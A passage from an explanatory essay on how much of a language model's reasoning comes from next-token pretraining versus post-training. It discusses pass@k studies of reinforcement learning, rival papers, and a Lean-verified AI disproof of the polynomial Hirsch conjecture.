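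The example shows how a base model differs from an assistant. But GPT-2 is tiny and old, as Piper partly acknowledges, so comparing it with Claude mixes the effect of post-training with the effects of size and better data. More recent base models can track what a character in a story knows, and some do it as well as post-trained models.

A reader commented below the column that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information in a chatbot is already in its base model. Astral Codex Ten reports the same view, that later training only adds layers to a prediction machine. "Layers" is misleading, because post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. The claim about information is more plausible. McCoy and colleagues likewise conjecture that next-word prediction shapes models more than instruction tuning does, because it makes up most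 of their training. Even if that is right, the base model isn't necessarily shallow.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Experiments can partly answer how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from its base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on checked answers. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

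Which model does better can depend heavily on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 60% and zero. On a single attempt, the trained model does better, averaging 30% compared with 3.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

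The researchers found this pattern across tasks in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also checked 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems that a base model solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models find good solutions more reliably, without adding new ways of reasoning.

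They did find such additions after distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, usually by being trained to predict the tokens in them. In these experiments, then, a form of token prediction extended what a model could do, while rewards for correct answers did not.

Other researchers disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at simple steps it can already perform, and that the model can then combine these steps into solutions the base model lacked. The paper also cites experiments with artificial tasks in which models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models, even when the base models had many attempts.

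Both sides could be partly right. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If later training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 12% of the time. No single step is new, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

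The result may also depend on the training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't improve a model on problems it never solves, because all its attempts earn the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its base model's limits. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

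Neither outcome supports the argument for shallow statistics. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has, then next-token prediction produced models that can sometimes reason through hard mathematics, which counts against premise 3. If it adds new abilities, then premise 1 leaves out an important part of how chatbots learned.

### The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

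On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. The mathematician Gil Kalai discussed the result the same month in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The conjecture concerned walks along the edges of polyhedra in many dimensions. A 20-dimensional cube, for example, has 40 flat faces and over a million corners, but one can walk between any two corners along at most 20 edges. The original Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos disproved in 2010, set the limit at the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. The polynomial version claimed only that the number of edges needed grows no faster than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. The disproof shows that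 no such polynomial exists.

The system can't have copied the disproof from its training text, because the polynomial version was still open. The disproof also passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so it doesn't just sound like mathematics. The result is therefore strong evidence that language models do more than repeat or recombine familiar phrases.

But the disproof can't show what next-token prediction alone produced, because OpenAI's current models have also been through extensive post-training. We can't tell from the disproof how much that training contributed, or whether the base model would ever have found the same argument. Finding out would require giving the base model the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts.
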